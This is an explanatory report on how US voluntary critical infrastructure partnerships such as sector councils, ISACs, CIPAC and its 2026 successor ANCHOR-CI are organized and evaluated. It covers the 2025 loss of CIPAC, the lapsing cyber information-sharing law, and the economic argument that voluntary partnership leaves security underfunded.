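# Evaluations of Voluntary Critical Infrastructure Partnerships and What They Predict for Frontier AI

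## How US voluntary infrastructure partnerships are organized and reviewed

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Examples include power grids, banks, water utilities, hospitals and telephone networks. Since 1998 the federal government has tried to protect them mainly through voluntary partnerships, in which companies and agencies meet, plan and exchange information about threats. Auditors and scholars have assessed these partnerships for nearly as long. Their work is now also useful for frontier AI, because officials and companies have proposed or created similar bodies for the developers of the most capable general AI models.

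### Why the government works through private owners

Private companies own most US critical infrastructure. Officials usually put the share at about 85 percent, a figure that appears in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor of federal programs, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is more cautious and says only that private companies own "much" of it.

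When an owner's equipment fails, part of the loss falls on people who have no say in how the owner runs it. In January 2019, a fire at one small gas pumping station in rural Michigan, run by the utility Consumers Energy, endangered the state's gas supply on the coldest day of the year. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers briefly halted production. Consumers Energy's own investigators concluded that the company had maintained the equipment properly.

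The partnership is voluntary, but some of the other things the government asks of infrastructure owners are not. A company can decline to join a council or ignore the advice it hears there. Owners keep final responsibility for judging and reducing the risk to their own assets. Participants get threat information from the government, analysis of national risks that few companies could do alone, and a chance to talk to officials outside a regulatory setting.

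A company in a voluntary partnership may also be regulated on other matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, enforces extensive safety rules on reactors. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipelines for years but chose to work with operators on voluntary standards. It issued binding orders only after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Agencies that both regulate a sector and partner with it usually keep the two roles separate.

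### From a 1998 directive to sixteen sectors

The model dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63. Clinton preferred that owners take part voluntarily and made market incentives the first choice, reserving regulation for "a material failure of the market". Each sector's lead agency would appoint a liaison official, who would find a private counterpart, and the two would draft a plan to assess and remove the sector's vulnerabilities. Clinton set a five-year deadline for the country to be able to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack.

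He also told officials to encourage industry to create an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Clinton's directive left the center's design to the private sector but suggested modeling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a technical clearinghouse with no regulatory or police role. The directive described a single center, but industry built separate ones for different sectors. The telecommunications industry had one in early 2000, according to the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). That December, a commission that Congress had set up to study terrorism described the ISACs as "still embryonic".

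The attacks of September 11, 2001 made a neglected program a priority. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002, and a presidential directive of December 2003 required DHS to write a national plan within a year. DHS published the National Infrastructure Protection Plan in June 2006, eighteen months late. The plan gave each sector two councils, one for industry and one for government, where PDD-63 had relied on two individuals. GAO counted 17 sectors at the time, and a later edition of the plan was supported by 18 sector plans.

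The United States has had 16 critical infrastructure sectors since 2013, when President Obama replaced the 2003 directive and shifted the emphasis from guarding particular assets against terrorists to keeping services running through any hazard. The sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transportation, and water. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inside the Department of Homeland Security, and President Biden's memorandum of April 2024 confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator for all 16 sectors.

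### What each body does

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sector coordinating council (SCC) | Companies and trade associations in one sector | Represents the sector in policy and planning |
| Government coordinating council (GCC) | Federal, state, local and tribal agencies | Coordinates the government side of the same sector |
| Sector risk management agency (SRMA), formerly sector-specific agency | The federal agency responsible for the sector | Leads the GCC and works with the SCC |
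| Information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) | Owners and operators, usually from one sector | Collects, analyzes and distributes threat information |
| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) | SCC and GCC members together | Provided the legal forum for confidential joint meetings, 2006 to 2025 |
| Enduring Security Framework (ESF) | The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, and technology, communications and defense firms | Works on threats known from intelligence |
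| Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) | NSA analysts and companies | Exchanges threat information and gives defense contractors security services |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | CISA and companies | Plans joint cyber defense and exchanges information daily |

An SCC is a policy body that comments on national plans, settles how its sector will share information, and gives the government a single point of contact. An ISAC is an operational body that runs a watch center, holds exercises and regularly issues alerts. GAO wrote in 2006 that ISACs gather and pass on information about threats and vulnerabilities and "are not to serve as policy-making bodies". A sector can have an active council and a weak ISAC, or the reverse, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. ISACs also do not correspond one-to-one with the 16 sectors; the National Council of ISACs listed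 24 members in July 2025.

SCCs choose their own members and leaders. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of executives who advised the President, found in *Sector Partnership Model Implementation* (2005) that some councils were made up only of owners and operators, others only of trade associations, and others of both. DHS wanted owners to lead the councils, but industry representatives objected that self-government meant picking their own officers. Who leads matters when evaluating a council because a trade association's officer may represent the association better than the sector, and some large companies belong to no association.

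DHS leads or co-leads 10 of the 16 Government Coordinating Councils (GCCs). Other agencies lead the rest, including the Treasury for finance, the Department of Energy for energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Cross-sector councils sit above the pairs of government and industry councils because a power failure quickly affects hospitals and banks too.

ESF, the CCC and JCDC developed outside this sector-by-sector design. They bring companies together around a threat or a task, and the government agencies that run them have their own intelligence or technical staff to contribute. JCDC is still active. In May 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, named it as a partnership through which the agency was deepening its work with industry, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*.

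### CIPAC and the open-meeting rules

CIPAC existed to solve a legal problem created by the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972 to make the outside groups that advise federal agencies publicly accountable. FACA applies to any committee or similar group that an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. The agency generally has to announce each meeting 15 days ahead, let the public attend, keep detailed minutes and open the committee's papers to inspection. It can close a meeting for certain reasons, but only with advance paperwork. An SCC that comments on a national security plan looks much like an advisory committee, and SCC members did not want to describe their weak points in public or wait two weeks to discuss an attack in progress.

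The National Infrastructure Advisory Council considered four ways to keep the sector coordinating councils (SCCs) outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). First, DHS could place the SCCs under a parent committee that itself followed FACA, but they would stay outside the act only as long as they gave no advice directly to officials. Most owners disliked this option so much that they predicted participation would effectively end. Second, DHS could classify the councils as "operational". Third, it could argue that the government had neither established nor used them. Both of these theories risked lawsuits, and a judge might have decided that DHS had persuaded industry to form the councils to evade the act. Fourth, the secretary could exempt the councils under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The panel recommended this option, although no secretary had ever used section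 871.

DHS followed the advice in March 2006 with *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the notice that created CIPAC. The department admitted in the notice that it had held back until then partly out of respect for open government. Members of an SCC and its matching GCC could now meet in any combination, at short notice and in private. CIPAC had no authority to set federal policy, and private members paid their own costs. DHS promised to announce scheduled meetings, keep a public membership list, and publish agendas and periodic reports as far as security allowed. A meeting of an SCC on its own was never a CIPAC meeting, so the councils could continue after DHS terminated CIPAC in March 2025. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a successor, ANCHOR-CI, followed in mid-2026.

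The exemption covered meetings and papers that FACA would otherwise have opened to the public. Companies that gave documents to DHS relied on a separate 2002 law that keeps such submissions confidential. They later also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some liability when they exchange cyber threat information.

Companies plainly valued the exemption, but the 2005 evidence of how much it mattered consists of owners predicting their own behavior. The chief executive of Mellon Financial and the chairman emerita of American Water led the panel's working group, and SCC chairs sat on its study group. These members knew their industries but also had a stake in the panel's conclusions.

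### Who evaluates the partnerships, and how

Most of the official evidence comes from GAO. The DHS Office of Inspector General audits the department internally, and the Congressional Research Service summarizes others' findings for members of Congress. A few academics also compare sectors or ask infrastructure owners how they decide what to spend on security.

GAO's 2006 study shows the usual method. Between October 2005 and August 2006, its staff reviewed planning documents and interviewed the agencies responsible for all 17 sectors, along with chairs or other leaders of 14 SCCs and a rail council. The interviews were structured, so everyone was asked the same questions about how far each council had got and what had helped or hindered it. GAO cautioned that these leaders "did not necessarily represent the views of each member". The study relied on leaders from 15 councils to represent thousands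 of companies, and its sample left out companies that had chosen not to take part.

In much of the later work, too, evaluators interview or survey people they can reach, often people whom an agency or council suggests, so the answers do not generalize statistically to a sector. The answers are still useful, because an obstacle that fifteen leaders independently name is probably real. But evaluators cannot use them to estimate how common an obstacle is across the sector, or to compare outcomes with what would have happened without the partnership.

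The available records are also flawed and incomplete. When the inspector general examined DHS's national list of critical assets in 2006, the list had grown from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069, ranging from nuclear plants to petting zoos. The total mostly reflected how contributors counted assets. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered subway stations individually. The Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive data on participation in SCCs and described rigorous empirical studies of the partnerships as scarce. The government has not done much to fill the gap. GAO reported in 2023 that only one SRMA, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked. CIPAC's confidentiality also kept outside researchers from watching the meetings.

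### The four links that evaluations test

The partnerships are based on the theory that if the government builds trust and makes it safer to share information, companies will share more and then invest more in protection than their own business interest would dictate. For this to work, companies have to take part, receive useful information, and change their defenses because of it, and breaches have to become rarer or less harmful as a result. Any evaluation tests at least one of these four steps.

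A water utility might join an ISAC and receive an alert that names a flaw in its pump controllers and describes how intruders are exploiting it. The utility's engineers fix the flaw that week instead of waiting for the next scheduled shutdown, and an intruder who tries the controllers a month later fails. The alert would not protect the utility if it had never joined, if the alert arrived after the intruder, or if nobody on staff had time to act on it.

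The evidence gets weaker at each step. Participation is the easiest to observe, although a membership list doesn't show who takes part or whether the most important companies are missing. Shared information should be judged by whether it is actionable, meaning specific and early enough for a recipient to change its defenses. Volume is a poor measure of this, because an ISAC can send thousands of alerts that its members already had from a commercial supplier.

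Improvements in companies' defenses are hard to attribute to a partnership, because a company that fixes a flaw after a briefing might have fixed it anyway. Breaches are even harder to use as a measure. Serious ones are uncommon, victims often keep them quiet, and a partnership that helps companies detect intrusions could raise the recorded number while security improves. Better data may come from a 2022 law in which Congress ordered mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, and DHS was still arranging town halls to collect comments on it in February 2026.

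Agencies therefore tend to report activity measures, such as meetings held, alerts sent, and members enrolled, rather than outcome measures, which record whether security improved. Activity measures relate only loosely to the first two links and not to the last two, where the public's interest almost entirely lies.

People who have read the same record disagree about whether and how these partnerships improve security, and they fall roughly into four camps. Supporters of the sector councils think they work because broad membership and legal protection let an industry and its government counterparts plan together before a crisis. Critics of the voluntary approach argue that companies, however well they cooperate, buy only as much security as their own business needs, which leaves protection against the wider risk to the public underfunded. Advocates of small classified forums such as ESF argue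 that results come from bringing together a few senior people with clearances to discuss the intelligence. Others favor the daily working-level collaboration that the CCC and JCDC aim for, in which analysts and engineers trade technical details, mostly without executives.

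## The case for sector councils and the loss of their legal forum

Supporters of the sector councils argue that companies and the government each have information the other needs. Companies know how their equipment works, which attacks are hitting it and what a successful attack would do, and officials mostly have to ask them. John Riggi, a former FBI official who advises the American Hospital Association on cybersecurity, made this argument to Cybersecurity Dive. He said the government in return gives companies foreign intelligence they cannot get elsewhere and threat information they would otherwise have to buy. Small operators with little money for security rely most on that free information.

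The exchange also depends on people who know each other. In the Axios article *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust*, Elizabeth Heathfield, an executive at the financial industry's FS-ISAC, said the necessary trust had taken decades to build. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the Health-ISAC, said that when a CISA employee who has worked on an incident with him calls, he drops everything to answer, and he expects the same in return. Councils help by bringing the same people together year after year, but because this trust is between individuals, a wave of resignations can destroy it even if every council survives.

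Supporters add that people in a private meeting will admit to problems they would hide elsewhere. A utility that describes a weakness in public also reveals it to attackers, and one that reports it to a regulator may face an inspection or a fine. CISA (2021) claimed that CIPAC lowered the risk of exposing vulnerabilities and helped people communicate in emergencies. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the meetings are private.

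Many supporters want industry to run the councils as well as sit on them. Kelly Rae Murray, who used to lead CISA's chemical security office, argues in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that self-government lets councils respond quickly to new problems and keeps members willing to speak frankly. She now heads an industry-led coordinating body, so she has a stake in the issue.

Some supporters of sector councils were not attached to CIPAC itself. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned electric utilities, told a congressional hearing in March 2025 that the effect of losing CIPAC would depend on what replaced it. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council conceded that CIPAC was imperfect but thought it had kept improving.

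Most of the positive evidence is testimony from participants. In February 2025, state election officials wrote a letter supporting their subsector's council and its briefings. As public servants, they are more credible witnesses than industry lobbyists would be, but they were also defending free federal help while the new administration was freezing CISA's election work.

Joint projects are somewhat firmer evidence. CISA and the information technology and telecommunications sectors ran a task force on securing technology supply chains, and the gas industry spent two years with JCDC on a plan to deal with state-backed attacks on pipelines. Neither side could easily have done this work alone. But the participants described the projects without measuring their effect on security, and the Congressional Research Service found that partnership initiatives more widely had a mixed record. Some drew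 little interest, while others appear to have helped active communities grow.

### What stopped after March 2025

DHS renewed CIPAC's charter for two years on September 9, 2024 (*Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2024), but ended the council six months later, on March 13, 2025. DHS directives issued that day also told agencies to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states. According to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*, the order covered several other advisory bodies, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. A DHS spokesperson said the aim was to remove redundancy and waste. On a call with members the next day, CISA said it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name".

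CIPAC's sudden end is a partial natural experiment. Companies had not been leaving it, and DHS offered no evidence that the councils were performing badly, so changes in the following months are better evidence of its effect than the predictions owners made in 2005. The experiment is only partial because every sector lost CIPAC at once, leaving no comparison group, and because the administration was also pushing out about a third of CISA's 3,300 staff and restricting official travel.

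The best account of the effects is Cybersecurity Dive's mid-2025 reporting, which drew on interviews with 14 representatives of the health care, water, energy and telecommunications sectors and four former senior officials. The table combines their accounts with what an industry source told Axios about the cross-sector call.

| Activity | What happened | Reason participants gave, or that the timing suggests |
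|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas cyber working groups | Industry withheld their findings from the government | Loss of CIPAC |
| Oil and gas spring meeting with officials | Industry canceled it | Loss of CIPAC |
| Telecommunications work with NSA on state-backed attacks | The sector froze it | Loss of CIPAC |
| Technology supply chain task force | Senior meetings fell through every week | Loss of CIPAC |
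| JCDC gas pipeline project | It stalled when nearly complete | Bureaucratic delays that began in late 2024 |
| Health sector's regular meetings with its federal agency | They stopped | Change of administration |
| Help from CISA's regional advisers | It disappeared in many states | Staff cuts |
| Cross-sector coordination call | It went ahead, with plans to continue | Not affected |
| Monthly classified threat briefing | It continued | A Biden project that Trump kept |

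The oil and gas industry is the clearest case. Its representative said companies would not share the working groups' products until they were sure CIPAC's protections were back, and they canceled the spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely say. The telecommunications sector also paused research on using AI to analyze threats, and took over more of an internet routing security project that the White House had led. Its work with NSA, which leads the ESF, was frozen while phone companies were dealing with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign of intrusions into their networks.

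Routine alerts were less affected. Weiss said information sharing in health care was taking "a minor hit", with alerts from CISA and the FBI arriving a bit more slowly. Riggi blamed leadership changes for delays at CISA and said sharing with the FBI was still very strong. This pattern makes sense if CIPAC mattered mainly for meetings where companies discussed their own weaknesses, since ISACs had been sending out warnings for years before CIPAC existed.

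In the water sector, one industry representative said that threat briefings had tapered off, while the Environmental Protection Agency said it was holding them as often as before. Another industry representative thought the monthly classified briefing, which is open to cleared industry officials, was better than the old practice of briefing smaller groups of leaders twice a year. So companies lost some kinds of contact with the government while another improved, and none of it depended on CIPAC alone.

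### Why less sharing does not prove better security

The oil and gas companies gave up meetings and joint work when CIPAC ended, which is good evidence that they valued it. But this does not show that CIPAC made pipelines or telephone networks more secure.

Companies can also value a forum because it gives them access to officials and a say in policy, and because it keeps embarrassing facts out of public view. Withholding information was also a way to press DHS for a replacement, whatever the companies' main motive. Most interviewees spoke anonymously, and many represented industries with an interest in restoring the old arrangement.

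Some companies may also have misunderstood what CIPAC protected. An opinion writer in CyberScoop notes that an exemption from FACA does not exempt records from the Freedom of Information Act, a separate law that lets anyone request government records, and calls the contrary belief a common misconception. Yet *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), by Mark Montgomery and Aarushi Garg of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, lists such requests among the fears that CIPAC eased. If company lawyers shared that belief, part of the drop in sharing came from losing a protection that CIPAC had never fully given. Other laws still covered some of the same material, including the 2002 law on confidential submissions to DHS.

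Evidence that security had suffered would have to come from the companies' systems, such as how long operators took to fix serious flaws, or how long intruders stayed undetected, before and after March 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and the staff cuts at CISA would complicate it. Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telecommunications networks do not settle the question either. They happened while CIPAC was fully operating, so the forum did not prevent them, but it may have helped companies find the intruders or limit the damage.

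Both sides in 2025 argued as if evidence on outcomes existed. CISA's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, defended the agency's reduced role by saying that a partnership is defined by outcomes such as reduced risk, not by the number of meetings. That is a fair standard, but she cited no outcomes. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the end of CIPAC, telling Axios that "what we are doing is not working at all", but gave no measurements. His judgment still helps balance the rest of the testimony, because an industry leader might have been expected to defend the forum.

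### ANCHOR-CI and the industry's own bodies

An industry source told Axios in March 2025 that CISA planned to introduce a replacement within the next quarter, but it took fifteen months. In January 2026, two witnesses from industry associations urged DHS at a House hearing to finish the replacement. An official said the department had briefed all the sector councils on its plan, but several sector representatives said they had heard little or nothing concrete.

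Kristi Noem, who ended CIPAC, was no longer secretary when DHS announced its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on June 30, 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* cites a source who said her successor, Markwayne Mullin, sympathized with companies that felt abandoned and wanted to repair the relationship. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years and can be renewed for two years at a time, without limit.

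The new framework keeps the sector and government councils and adds three kinds of council. Cross-sector councils deal with dependencies between kinds of infrastructure, industry councils serve businesses that span several sectors, and regional councils cover particular areas. Companies such as cloud providers and data center operators, which Murray says have long lacked an obvious sector to belong to, might fit into an industry council. Meetings can still be private, because the secretary exempted ANCHOR-CI from FACA too.

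Control over membership has changed much more. Agencies can now recommend members, but CISA's director, not the sector, makes the final decision and can add participants. Annie Fixler and Nidhi Ummettala, in FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), argue that this could help CISA assemble the right people quickly, without waiting for an industry to agree. They note that CISA's industry advisers complained in 2022 that sectors differed widely in their ability to contribute to national work. Murray, by contrast, predicts that federal approval could add delay and discourage frank talk.

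CISA's new power may fix councils that leave out important companies, but only if those companies want to join. The director can approve a pipeline operator's membership but cannot make its engineers disclose anything. Members will probably say less if they think officials chose the council for political reasons. FDD's analysts support the change but want CISA to publish its criteria and let sectors nominate members.

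Sources disagree on whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. Smart Cities Dive wrote that it lacks CIPAC's "liability protections", and Jennifer Lyn Walker, of the water industry's ISAC, called their absence concerning. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) repeats the complaint. Fixler and Ummettala say that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

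The charters support FDD's reading, at least on the main point. The protection in CIPAC's charter (DHS, 2022) was the FACA exemption, which ANCHOR-CI keeps. Protection from lawsuits comes from the 2015 sharing law instead. But the new notice is less detailed than the old charter. According to Murray, it leaves out many of the provisions on ethics, meeting procedures, membership lists and recordkeeping, which CISA will presumably put into bylaws. Until it does, company lawyers have less guidance than before, and cautious ones may advise waiting.

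By early December 2026, there was no public account of a council meeting under ANCHOR-CI, though one could have taken place unnoticed because the meetings are private. Meanwhile, CISA has found a more direct way to reach some companies. In November, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reported that the agency had identified about 100 vital infrastructure companies for talks on strengthening their systems.

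Industry has also built forums that don't need the department's permission. Murray's organization, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, is a nonprofit founded in April 2026. It admits infrastructure owners, trade associations, technology suppliers, academics and government agencies. She argues that a company with sites across the country could not staff every sector and regional council, so a single cross-sector forum would save it time.

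A second body, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, hoped to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, Geller (2026) reported in May in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. The alliance's founders include the utilities Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. It later grew to nearly 50 companies in six sectors, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. A press release carried by Business News This Week, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, announced on November 25 that chief executives from six more sectors had joined.

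Both bodies show that companies will pay to cooperate when the federal forum fails. This supports the defenders' claim that owners want to work together, but it weakens the claim that cooperation needs a government charter. However, neither body can perform CIPAC's main function. Members of a company alliance can discuss weaknesses privately among themselves, but if the alliance advises federal officials as a group, it may be subject to the open-meeting rules that CIPAC existed to avoid.

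### Where the 2015 sharing law stands

The liability shield in the 2015 sharing law extends to antitrust claims and covers threat indicators, such as the internet address of a server attackers are using. Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and let it lapse on September 30, 2025. It has since renewed the law through short-term funding bills, first until January 30, 2026, and then until September 30, 2026. A further stopgap extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

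This uncertainty also tests how far sharing depends on legal protection, and the effect looks smaller than it did with CIPAC. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he has not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. He attributes a drop in CISA alerts to lower federal staffing and budgets rather than to the law.

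Daniel's evidence is one leader's impression, and the law was in force again for most of the period. His members also share technical details about attackers, which is less risky than telling officials about weaknesses in one's own pipeline controls. Still, the contrast suggests that established sharing can survive some legal uncertainty, especially when the information is about attackers rather than the companies themselves.

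Companies nevertheless want a permanent law. Thirty-five business associations, including the Edison Electric Institute, asked congressional leaders in a November 1, 2026, letter to keep a provision of the House defense bill that would extend the law through 2035. The provision would also add a definition of AI to the law, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Daniel would like the definitions to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of an AI model on the original's answers, and that change would matter to any AI-ISAC.

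The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. He will not support a long extension without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He will lose the chair in January 2027 because the Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

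On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a year-end bill that might include both government funding and the defense act. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that negotiators had not yet released a text, so it was unclear whether the ten-year extension would survive. If Congress passes only another short-term funding bill, it could renew the sharing law for a few more weeks or months, as it has done before.

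## The case that voluntary partnership leaves security underfunded

A permanent sharing law would make it safer for companies to exchange information. Critics of the voluntary approach think it would not address the main problem, which is that companies have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

Critics of voluntary partnership reject the official theory that trust and shared information lead companies to invest beyond their own business interest. They argue that a company buys a security measure only if it costs less than the company's own losses would without it. *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (Carr, 2016) describes infrastructure owners in the United States and Britain as accepting responsibility for securing their systems as long as prevention is cheaper than an outage. *The Challenge of Protecting Critical Infrastructure*,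 in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same point about terrorism and natural disasters.

The critics add that much of the harm from a serious failure falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. After the Michigan gas fire, for example, carmakers lost production. A threat briefing can inform a company about such harm but doesn't make the company pay for it. If all this is right, voluntary bodies will produce less security than the public needs, however well they run.

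### A worked example

In this invented example, a gas company faces a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected loss, which is the damage multiplied by its probability, is 100 units a year. The company would bear 20 of those units in repairs and lost sales, and its customers and neighbors would bear the other 80. The company can buy any of three protective measures, whose effects add up.

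| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented, everyone | Expected loss prevented, company only | Does the company buy it? | Does the public gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 5 | 40 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Separate control network | 10 | 30 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Backup control room | 15 | 10 | 2 | No | No |

The company buys only the training. It spends 5 units, and 60 units of expected loss remain, 48 of them borne by other people. Buying the separate network as well would reduce the total of spending and expected loss from 65 units a year to 45.

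The same thing happens with any measure that costs more than a fifth of the loss it prevents but less than all of it. Suppose a company bears a share *s* of the loss, and a measure that costs *c* prevents a total loss of *B*. The company buys the measure when *c* is less than *s* × *B*, but the public gains whenever *c* is less than *B*.

Now suppose officials give the company a free threat briefing. This might make protection cheaper. For example, engineers could learn from it which part of the network to separate first. If the separate network's cost falls from 10 units to 5, the company will buy it, since it saves the company 6. If the cost falls only to 7, the company will still refuse, although the public would gain 23 units.

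The company might instead learn from the briefing that an attack is twice as likely as it had thought, which doubles every loss in the table. The separate network then saves the company 12 units, so it pays the 10. The backup control room now prevents 20 units of loss for a cost of 15, but the company turns it down because it would save only 4 units itself. The briefing has improved security but left unfunded a more expensive measure that would benefit the public.

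Reassuring news has the opposite effect. If the briefing halves the estimated risk, the training costs 5 units and saves the company only 4, so the company drops it even though it would still prevent 20 units of loss. A briefing changes the company's estimates of the loss and of the cost of preventing it, but the company still bears a fifth of the loss in each of these cases.

### What companies and governments report

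*The Private Sector and the Role of Risk and Responsibility* (Hayes and Ebinger, 2011) looked at how companies decide what to spend on protection against terrorism. Its survey built on earlier interviews with 15 senior security and business professionals from companies and government. The interviewees largely agreed that a company should guard against damage to its own facilities, and that it owed nothing when an attack damaged only other people's property and harmed only them. They disagreed about attacks on a company's property that hurt outsiders, which is the case that matters here.

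Several interviewees also believed that the government would cover the losses from a catastrophe. That belief makes the problem worse. If the gas company expected the government to cover half of its own 20 units of loss, it would bear only 10, and even the training would no longer be worth buying.

Hayes and Ebinger surveyed subscribers to *Government Security News*, a trade magazine, and received 158 usable responses. They used a statistical model to compare several possible influences on spending, including a sense of social responsibility, attitudes to risk and the company's finances. They concluded that a company's own cost-benefit analysis mattered most. Altruism seems to have played some part too, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2019.

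Hayes and Ebinger's study, the one usually cited for the claim that companies set security spending by their own cost-benefit calculations, supports it only indirectly. They used a 16-item scale of good management as a stand-in for how companies weigh costs against benefits, reasoning that well-run companies are better at telling good investments from bad. Their lowest spending category ran from zero to $500,000, so a company that spent nothing looked the same as one that spent $400,000. The respondents were readers who chose to reply, and some worked in the public sector. Ransomware hits companies far more often than terrorists do, so the same calculation should justify more spending on cybersecurity than on guarding against bombs.

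A 2016 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, found that governments and businesses struggled to divide responsibility for protecting infrastructure. The OECD's *Good Governance for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2019) reports on a later survey, which 25 member countries answered in 2017 and 2018. Four-fifths of them had set up ways to share information with operators, and these were usually voluntary. Governments relied more on guidelines, training and threat information than on inspections, sector regulations and compulsory continuity plans. The OECD warned that the voluntary approach "does not necessarily guarantee" incentives strong enough to produce sufficient investment.

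The OECD also described two reasons companies might hold back that the worked example leaves out. Operators may fear having to pay to fix their weaknesses once officials know about them. They may also fear that competitors will benefit from a safer system without contributing to it. Minimum standards help with the second problem because each company knows its rivals have to pay too.

But the survey counted only the tools that governments used. It did not measure what operators spent or whether countries with stricter rules were better protected, so the warning about investment rests mainly on economic reasoning. The OECD saw voluntary tools as typical of young policies and as a way to build the trust that would make later rules easier to accept, and it did not think governments were wrong to start with them.

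### The academic critique

Carr extends the argument from company budgets to partnership itself. She compared American and British cybersecurity strategies and spoke informally with officials, infrastructure companies and security firms over 18 months. She argues that governments treat national cybersecurity as a public good, while companies treat it as a matter of money and reputation. Official strategies obscure this difference by emphasizing common challenges.

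Government and industry also disagree about who should deal with which attackers. In written evidence to a 2005 congressional hearing, one expert reported that industry thought the government should handle organized crime, terrorists and hostile states, leaving companies to deal with lesser hackers. The first group is the most likely to cause widespread harm, so companies that take this view will plan least for the attacks that matter most to everyone else. Carr concludes that a partnership needs either shared interests or binding rules, and that this one has "neither shared interests nor rules in sufficient quantity".

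Her interviews are anonymous, and she uses them more to illustrate the argument than to prove it. Her claim that companies underinvest rests partly on economists' work on technology research, which applies to security only by analogy. One result she cites is evidence against that claim. GAO reported in 2010 that four of the five sectors it examined were carrying out agreed plans and recommended practices to a great or moderate degree. The exception was information technology, on which the other four depend. But companies can meet the government's expectations and still underinvest if officials ask only for what companies are willing to do.

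Dunn-Cavelty and Suter (2009), in *Public–Private Partnerships are no silver bullet*, acknowledge the growing criticism but call cooperation "not only useful, but inevitable". They want the government to supervise companies less closely and instead coordinate networks of companies that regulate themselves, choosing tools to motivate them. Carr objects that voters can hold elected officials responsible for national security, but not a network of companies. The proposal also leaves the funding problem open, because companies in a self-regulating network will make the same calculations about security spending as they do on their own unless the government's tools include payments or penalties.

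Carr is less definite about the remedy. She writes that some regulation is necessary because market incentives fall short, but in her conclusion she declines to say that regulation is the answer.

### Reasons the gap may be smaller

A failure can cost a company more than the repair bill. The OECD notes that operators have a strong interest in protecting their reputation and keeping services running. If bad publicity raised the gas company's expected loss from 20 units to 40, the separate network would save the company 12 units, and the company would buy it.

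Reputation is a weaker incentive when customers cannot leave, as with most water utilities, or when nobody outside the company knows what went wrong. Korea addresses the secrecy by publishing rankings from yearly safety checks on 21 types of infrastructure. This complicates the case for CIPAC, because the privacy that let companies admit weaknesses also protected them from embarrassment. As a possible compromise, Finland's emergency supply agency shows energy companies how their continuity plans compare with one another's, without telling the public. A council could do the same and keep its meetings closed.

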